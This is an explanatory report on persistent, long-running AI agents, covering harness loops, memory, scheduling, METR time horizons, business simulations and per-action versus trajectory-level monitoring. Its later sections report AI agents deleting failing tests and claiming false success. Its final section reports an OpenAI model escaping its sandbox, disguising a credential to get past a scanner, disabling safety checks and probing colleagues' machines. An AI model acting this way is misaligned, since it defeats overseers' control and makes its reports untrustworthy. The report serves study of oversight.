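# Persistent long-running AI agents: oversight, resource use and the environments they act in

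## What is a persistent AI agent, and how does it keep running?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running inside a program that lets it act. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model reaches its goal or something stops it. A long-running agent works on one task for hours, days or weeks with little or no human input. A persistent agent keeps its memory and standing instructions after a task ends, and either keeps acting or can wake itself.

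For a couple of years, most people knew agents as a chat window that worked for a few minutes and then forgot everything. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) describes much longer runs, citing internal tests at the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote code on its own for more than 30 hours, and a Google service, introduced in April 2026, for agents that run for days at a time.

Any such agent has at least a developer, the company that trains or supplies the model, and an operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can change its permissions. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of six persistent agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, calls them the "provider" and the "owner". The developer shapes the agent through training and built-in constraints, and the operator does so through instruction files, tool permissions and settings. Often a separate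 party makes the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop, gives it tools, stores its memory and restarts it. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants, works with whichever model its user picks.

### The loop, and what ends it

Most agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, run the same loop, as Prakash observes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026). Suppose an agent has to fix a faulty program. The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions, the goal and a list of available tools. The model reads this text and writes a continuation, in this case a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, including error messages, to the end of the text. The model then rereads the whole text from the start and asks to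 open the file where the error occurred. The cycle repeats until the tests pass.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent loses any information about the run that is missing from the text.

That text cannot grow indefinitely. Every model has a context window, which is the limited amount of text it can use at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). If the window holds W tokens, the standing instructions take up s, and each step adds a tokens on average, then an agent with no further help has room for about (W − s) / a steps. With a window of one million tokens, instructions of 20,000 and 2,000 tokens a step, the run ends after 490 steps, or much sooner if the agent opens a few large files. Its work may suffer before that, because models get steadily worse as the window fills. Osmani calls this "context rot", and he knows of no planned window that would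 hold a 24-hour run.

### How a run outlasts its context window

The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier text in the window with a shorter summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation nears the limit, the harness condenses the older turns into one entry, saves that entry in the transcript and leaves recent messages unchanged. If the model returns an error because the text is already too long, the harness compacts it and tries again. Inspect's *Compaction* describes the same method in the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, where compaction starts by default at 90 per cent of the window.

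Compaction frees space in the model's context window but loses detail. OpenClaw keeps the full history on disk, though after compaction the model receives only the summary. Both programs can therefore prompt the agent to save important material to memory before they compact.

A memory file is a document outside the context window that the agent can write to and read back. Osmani borrows a comparison from Anthropic, likening a long project without such files to one whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The simplest way to use these files is a short script that programmers call the Ralph loop. It picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from that task and the notes so far, and calls the agent. Then it runs tests, adds the outcome to a progress file, updates the list and starts again. Each pass begins with an almost empty window,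 so the agent relies on the files to continue the project.

Anthropic's more elaborate version divides the work between two agents. The first runs once, at the start, and writes a list of features and a set-up script. The harness then starts the second, a coding agent, repeatedly. In each session, the coding agent works on one feature, runs the tests, leaves a progress note and saves the code. The prompt forbids it to remove or edit tests, because agents often delete a failing test so that the results show no failures. Anthropic found that summaries were not enough for very long jobs, so for those its harness discards the whole session and starts a new one from a handoff file.

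Crashes need a different solution. Osmani describes an agent that works through 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a checkpoint, a saved record of its progress, it has to start over. Durable execution, the subject of Prakash's article, applies the same idea to individual steps. The harness records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a failure, it runs the program again from the beginning, but uses the recorded result for each completed step instead of repeating the action. An agent that has already ordered goods can thus return to waiting for the delivery. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for September 2026 list a similar new feature, the ability to resume eligible interrupted tasks after a restart.

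### Three meanings of "long-running"

Osmani distinguishes three things engineers mean by a persistent, long-running agent. The first is an agent working on a long task, whose many steps depend on one another, so the agent must plan and be able to recover from a mistake made ten steps earlier. Success depends mostly on the model. The second is a process that runs for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times, which depends mostly on the harness. The third is an agent whose identity lasts beyond any one task. It gathers memories, learns its user's preferences and stays available.

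Real systems often combine these, but they can easily occur separately. Prakash's main example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The execution lasts most of a month, but the agent works only in short bursts, and none of that work has to be difficult.

The best-known measure covers only long tasks. The research organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at work that would take a person ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner. The time horizon doesn't show whether an agent can recover from a crash or remember anything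 the next day.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines lasting identity by three conditions that can be checked against a system. The agent must be recoverable as the same agent after an interruption, own lasting records that it can change, and be able to use those records in later actions. It doesn't have to run continuously, so an agent that wakes once a day and acts on yesterday's notes qualifies. Running all day isn't enough if the agent wipes its records between requests. This category is broader than persistent agents because it includes assistants that keep memories between sessions but run only when a user opens a session.

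The distinction matters to Ding and colleagues because it changes what safety checks must cover. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer mostly has to establish that the prompt is clean and the actions are authorised. If it keeps records, a stored password can still open an account long after the user meant the access to lapse, and a summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence. Inspecting the current prompt catches neither problem. They exempt only truly short-lived records from this concern, and argue that lasting records with real consequences are common because agents in large-scale use already accumulate credentials, permissions, user preferences and lists of open tasks.

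### OpenClaw through a day

OpenClaw combines these parts into an agent with no set stopping point. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented one. Its central process, called the Gateway, connects the model to messaging apps, tools, memory and a scheduler.

The agent's character and duties are stored in a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, USER.md for the user's preferences, MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated log for each day. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, on the first turn of a session the harness copies the main files into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. The model receives the system prompt again with every later turn, which is consistent with the report by Shapira and colleagues that their agents received the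 files each time. By default, OpenClaw cuts off any one file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, so if an operator keeps adding rules, the model may not receive all of them.

An agent might send a briefing on the calendar and overnight mail at seven each morning. This is a scheduled job, or cron job, which can run in its own session and deliver its result to a chosen chat. The timing does not depend on the model. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway and the job definitions are stored in a database, so a restart does not erase them. Scheduled jobs do not run while the Gateway is off.

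Later the operator sends a message while the agent is busy. By default, the harness lets a running tool finish, skips the queued steps and shows the model the new message so that it can redirect the current work. The operator can also choose a setting that aborts the run instead.

Between messages, a timed signal called the heartbeat wakes the agent to check whether there is anything to do. As OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described it in July 2026, the signal came every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The 30-minute default meant 48 wake-ups a day if hours were not restricted. At each heartbeat, the harness sent the model a fixed prompt that referred to a checklist in the file HEARTBEAT.md and included instructions to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The harness hid that reply from the user. The tasks in a sample checklist were to scan the inboxes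 for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day and note what was missing when a task got stuck. If the checklist was empty, OpenClaw skipped the model call to save money. If the file did not exist, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do.

By November 2026 OpenClaw had made heartbeats part of its ordinary scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates a single job, "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes by default but waits until the agent is idle. The operator can edit, disable or permanently delete it. The harness no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. Instead, each job can have private notes, which the agent can rewrite while that job runs.

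The agent can also change the text that guides it. In the February study, the agents had permission to rewrite every file in their folders, including their operating instructions. OpenClaw's July documentation suggested a line operators could add to the heartbeat prompt so that the agent would replace an outdated checklist without being asked. These changes don't require retraining the model. The agent writes a sentence to a file, and the harness loads that file into a later session, where the sentence appears alongside the operator's own instructions.

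Hermes, a similar agent made by Nous Research, cannot create new scheduled jobs while running one, which removes one way its activity could grow out of control. The heartbeat prompt in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* instructs the agent to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed, so that an idle check does not lead to unnecessary work.

An agent with a timer, a scheduler and editable instructions can pursue its own projects, for example by writing a to-do list into its heartbeat checklist and working through it one wake-up at a time. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents hardly ever did this. The agents asked their operators for detailed instructions instead, even one with orders to act autonomously, and they rarely created scheduled jobs without direction. Getting an agent to check email and reply where appropriate took several days.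 At first it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when it should stop.

This is weak evidence about agents in general. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an update on 10 February, which may partly explain the disuse, and the models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) have since had stronger successors. It does show that an agent can have the means to act on its own without regularly using them.

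### Set going and forgotten

*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an interview with the Harvard professor of law and computer science, is an early statement of the worry about such systems. Zittrain treats being an agent as a matter of degree. He pictures three dials that run from 0 to 11, and the higher the settings, the more a system counts as an agent.

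AI agents vary in how autonomous they are and in how far they can act beyond a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program from doing harm outside it. With some autonomy, a system takes a goal from a person and works out the means, which may be means the person would have ruled out. A chatbot only produces text until someone connects it to a pizza chain or a market, when its output can order pizzas or place trades.

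The third dial is "set-it-and-forget-it", which Zittrain explains with an analogy from physics. In Aristotle's account, an object moves only while something pushes it, whereas in Newton's it keeps moving until something stops it. Most services are Aristotelian because somebody has to keep paying for them, which makes that person check on them now and then and leaves a trail back to them. An agent can be Newtonian and keep running unchanged even though whoever started it "might be long gone". Zittrain sees no need for exotic technology, since people already reserve domain names for ten years by paying in advance and could buy ten years of computing the same way. His nastiest example is a curse, in which someone pays $500 for an agent to make a particular person miserable wherever they appear online, then forgets the grudge while the agent continues.

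These were thought experiments. The precedents in the interview, such as the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet much further than its author intended, involved no language models. But considering autonomy and persistence separately helps with the evidence from OpenClaw. An agent that keeps asking for instructions has little autonomy, but its persistence does not depend on that. The Gateway sends the wake-up every half hour whether or not the model acts without instructions, and it will continue after the operator has lost interest, as long as the machine runs and someone pays for the model.

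## How long can agents work, and how reliably?

An agent can be reactivated many times without completing a difficult task. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

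### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions as the agent and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

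An agent then attempts every task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. Reviewers check the runs that look like reward hacks, in which the agent gets the score without doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the predicted chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, or h × 4^(−1/β). Both horizons come from the same curve, and a flat curve puts them far apart.

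METR uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because each problem can be solved separately.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

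### From two hours to a working week

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, in November. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours in February, then lowered that to about 12 in March after correcting a statistical mistake.

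In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve to find the task length at which success drops to half requires failures as well as successes. When a model solves most of the longest tasks in the set, that length is at or beyond the limit of the data.

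*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure deserves less trust than the 2025 ones because it is third-hand and METR estimated the length of the new tasks instead of timing people on all of them.

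The published doubling times differ mainly because they start from different years.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, from press accounts | not stated | 3.6 months | 10 times |

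The choice matters a good deal for forecasts. In April 2026 Osmani used the seven-month figure to project that agents would handle day-long tasks by 2028. If the November figure is even roughly right, agents reached that level at least a year earlier than projected.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person differs from another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains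 untested.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Most people who hand over a day's work want better odds than one in two. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50 per cent horizon is its half-life:

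P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so an agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

METR measured Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, on the same tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both horizons for o3 and GPT-5.

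| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The prediction is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 it is too high by a factor of more than three. The mistake that METR corrected in March explains little of this, because the correction lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by at most a fifth. Lowering the Opus 4.5 figure by a fifth would still give a prediction of 74 minutes.

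So one constant failure rate doesn't describe the pooled results, and a third of the headline figure is too long to be a safe length for delegated work. Opus 4.5's success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if mistakes accumulated steadily. An agent with a constant failure rate and 80 per cent success at 27 minutes would fall to 50 per cent at 84 minutes, whereas Opus 4.5 reached 50 per cent only at 289. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that agents get worse as a run goes on.

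A mixture of tasks with different failure rates is enough to produce that pattern. Suppose 55 per cent of tasks suit the model and have a half-life of 35 hours, while the other 45 per cent don't and have a half-life of 33 minutes. If the failure rate is constant within each group, the combined success rate is 80 per cent at 27 minutes and 50 per cent at 289 minutes, which matches the measurements. These groups are invented, but GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others, which suggests a similar mixture. The data therefore can't rule out a constant failure rate within any one kind of task.

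The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. All three measured 80 per cent horizons lie in this flat range, where a small change in success rate moves the horizon a long way. Part of the mismatch may come from forcing a smooth curve through this range.

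The two formulas give very different results at higher reliability. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

### Work that nobody designed as a test

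METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The task times come from people who had no prior context, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

METR's November update includes work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on office work from Epoch AI, another research organisation, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

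The most detailed figures from ordinary use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved.

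These numbers provide a second, rougher test of the constant rate. If the rate is constant, success in the longer band should be about the square of success in the shorter one, because the tasks are twice as long. That predicts 21 per cent in October and 5 per cent in March. The actual figures were 35 and 13 per cent, again well above the prediction.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

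Naam extrapolates the benchmark side of that comparison by converting models' scores on a general capability index into horizons. The two sides also measure time differently. He says an expert who knows the field might finish a METR task in as little as a tenth of the listed time. If that held throughout, the gaps would shrink to about four and three. His plain numbers are better supported. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on about half of tasks lasting a few hours and were dependable only for tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

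### How long agents run in practice

Most runs are far shorter than the models' horizons would allow. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined how long Claude Code works in a single turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn, longer than all but one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious jobs. A job can also last longer than a single turn, since a person can answer the agent's question and send it back to work.

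Heavy users now get many hours of work a day from agents by running several at once. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the work OpenAI's agents did each day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher, or from 4 hours to over 45. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. We can infer little from this total about how long any one agent worked alone.

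Some single projects have gone on much longer. Osmani reports that one of the 30-hour coding runs at Anthropic produced an 11,000-line chat application similar to Slack. Another project there took a few days. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, took 11 days, but people supervised it, so its length can't be compared with that of an unattended run.

### Keeping a shop

Unlike a coding project, running a business is an open-ended series of easy decisions, with no finished product to test. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates a small vending business. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. A full run uses more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window, so the agent has to rely on notes and a searchable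 memory.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that failed, usually after a small error. An agent would assume an order had arrived, fail to stock the machine, then misread everything that followed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed, saw the daily $2 charge continue, and tried to report it to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes.

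Running out of memory doesn't seem to have caused the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the agents broke down and when their context windows filled up, so a bigger window alone would not have prevented the failures.

Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. It covers a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. The newer models kept trading through the year but fell far short of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn.

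Anthropic tried the same idea with real goods. In Project Vend, which it ran with Andon Labs in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's office for about a month while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it directed payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

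The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, largely eliminated loss-making weeks. It used better models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and an improved harness. Anthropic gave the agent a customer database and better stock records, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic thought these procedures helped more than adding a second agent as chief executive, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Because the models and the harness changed together, it's impossible to tell from the trial how much each contributed.

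### Do long runs fail unnoticed?

Broken software can go unnoticed for months, whereas a shop's losses show up in its accounts. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, thinks this delay explains most stories of agents that coded for days without help. In what Gorman, who trains software developers, calls "silent failing", an agent fails at one task, reports success and carries on, and later tasks build on the error. Agents also delete failing tests, or write code that returns the expected answer without computing it.

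His evidence comes partly from mutation testing, in which a programmer plants faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. In the projects he considers, this testing usually shows that the code could well be broken without the owner knowing. He also cites two public experiments in which agents worked over long runs, building a web browser at Cursor and a C compiler at Anthropic, and says that neither program worked. He argues that nobody has corroborated any case of reliable long-run autonomy, and doubts that this kind of technology will ever achieve it.

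The engineers who build long-running agents accept much of the diagnosis. Osmani writes that models overrate their own work and report that it is finished when it isn't. He recommends that the operator write down testable conditions for completion before the run starts, so that the agent can't redefine the job halfway through, and that a separate agent evaluate the work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, divides the work further among planners that hand out tasks, workers that carry them out, and judges that decide when a round is finished.

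Simple arithmetic shows why checks could help so much. If an agent makes a fatal error in 1 per cent of its steps, it has a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200 steps. That chance rises to 82 per cent if checks catch and repair nine in ten errors, but only to 37 per cent if they catch and repair half. The result depends almost entirely on how many errors the checks miss, and on whether they miss the same ones as the agent.

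Research gives Gorman some support on this point. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless something outside the model shows them what is wrong. Project Vend's lenient chief executive is a small example of a checker that shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. The survey also reports that a substantial share of the successes on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, are due to weak tests or leaked answers. A single pass or fail at the end is less informative for longer tasks, so researchers increasingly score the steps along the way.

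Checks work best where a trusted answer already exists. Over a few days, Claude Opus 4.6 built a Boltzmann solver, a program that cosmologists use to model the early universe, and its results agreed with those of an established program to within 1 per cent. Osmani presents this as a leading example, and it counts against the claim that long runs produce only an illusion of success. But most projects have no finished version to compare with, and one success doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

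Gorman's forecast that agents will never become reliable is much harder to defend than his account of the present. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, but only to 35 per cent, which is still unreliable. The figure also doesn't separate failures that agents admitted from those that someone had to discover.

More skilled agents don't necessarily report their work more honestly. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. On a long run, the next session of the same agent often reads that description.

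## Why is checking each action not enough on a long run?

Most agents work under a permission system that checks one action at a time. The harness blocks forbidden actions, asks the user to approve sensitive ones and allows the rest. Some safety checks also cover earlier context, but usually only the most recent part, according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting risk in long runs.

Checking each action works well when the action itself is harmful, such as deleting a database. It works less well on a long run because acceptable steps can combine to cause harm, and because an agent that runs longer has more chances to do harm.

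### Harm from acceptable steps

Suppose an agent has to summarise customer feedback for the team. It searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves what it needs to a working file and sends the summary through an external email service. The task calls for each of these steps, but the message includes raw customer data, so the agent has leaked it. This example comes from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which also tests how much it helps a monitor to know the history of the run.

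One study ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 of the runs for testing. A separate model, which judged each step with no memory of earlier ones, caught 20 of the 38 test runs that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 that didn't. When it could also see the three most recent actions, it caught 22 and wrongly flagged 16. Another monitor kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. It caught 36 and wrongly flagged 4.

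The monitor's real advantage is probably smaller, because Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled the violations with the same kind of rules that their monitor used to track the agent. Those rules were mostly based on which tool the agent used and couldn't check what an email contained, so an agent that removed the customers' details before sending could still count as a violator. The small gain from three extra actions is stronger evidence, because these runs averaged eight steps and three actions covered over a third of a typical run. They would cover almost none of a run of thousands of steps.

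### How small risks add up

If each action has a chance p of causing harm, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

| Actions | Risk of 1 in 10,000 each | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each |
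|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A persistent agent can take more than 10,000 actions without doing anything ambitious. If it wakes every half hour and takes five actions each time, it passes that number in six weeks.

In practice the chances of harm from each action aren't independent, and this can greatly change the overall risk. Suppose that 99 per cent of runs carry no risk, while in the remaining 1 per cent each action has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm. The average risk per action is still 1 in 10,000. But over 10,000 actions the dangerous runs are almost certain to cause harm, so the overall chance is 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the chances were independent. An operator who knows only the average can't tell which case applies.

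Risks seem to cluster in certain kinds of task. In simulated tasks, once an agent doing research and correspondence had reached even a mild level of risk, it had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. For system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5 per cent from any starting point.

Risk can also change during a run. It falls if the operator closes a gap after a near miss, and rises if an agent that has met an obstacle starts looking for ways around it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, proved a version of the calculation that allows for all this. Suppose that, however a run has gone so far, the next opportunity for harm carries a risk of at least ε. The agent then gets past each opportunity safely with a chance of at most 1 − ε, so the chance of harm within n opportunities is at least

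1 − (1 − ε)^n

If the risk per action never falls below 1 in 10,000, the chance of harm is at least 63 per cent, even if the actions are not independent. With the same minimum risk, harm is certain on a run that never ends and never runs out of opportunities for harm. This result does not apply to the two-group example, because most of its runs carry no risk.

An agent that runs forever is certain to do harm eventually only if the minimum risks at successive opportunities add up to an infinite total. A risk can stay above zero and still fall too fast for that. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves after every safe step, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000, however long the agent runs. So the claim that a never-ending agent must eventually do harm depends on whether anything keeps driving the risk down. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit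 a violation, but they built that result into their model, in which an agent's exposure to sensitive data can grow but never shrink.

### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model whose persistence made it more dangerous as a run went on. The model was an unreleased, general-purpose one, designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring when it began to do things that the tests before deployment had not caught.

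In one evaluation, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, but its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point. This one searched for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its work publicly.

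OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the writer Ed Zitron mocked "escaping sandbox" as a dramatic way to say the model ignored instructions. The model did have two conflicting instructions, and choosing the wrong one could be an ordinary mistake, but the hour it then spent getting past a barrier is harder to explain as a mistake.

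In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

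OpenAI presents this as a sequence of steps that could each look acceptable while leading to an outcome nobody would approve. That description fits what the scanner could detect, but the model stated its purpose openly in its comments, so anyone reading them could have objected at that step.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that better results on them went with safer behaviour in use.
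- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and to remember its instructions better on long runs.
- It added trajectory-level monitoring, which judges what the whole sequence of actions is leading to. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the actions taken and the monitor's interventions.

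To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The comparison is inexact because the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour again and OpenAI couldn't perfectly rebuild the original conditions.

The company gives three examples of what the safeguards missed. The model started a second coding session with the usual safety checks switched off, although it didn't need to. When a resource disappeared, it explored its user's other live machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter some of other employees' machines. When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

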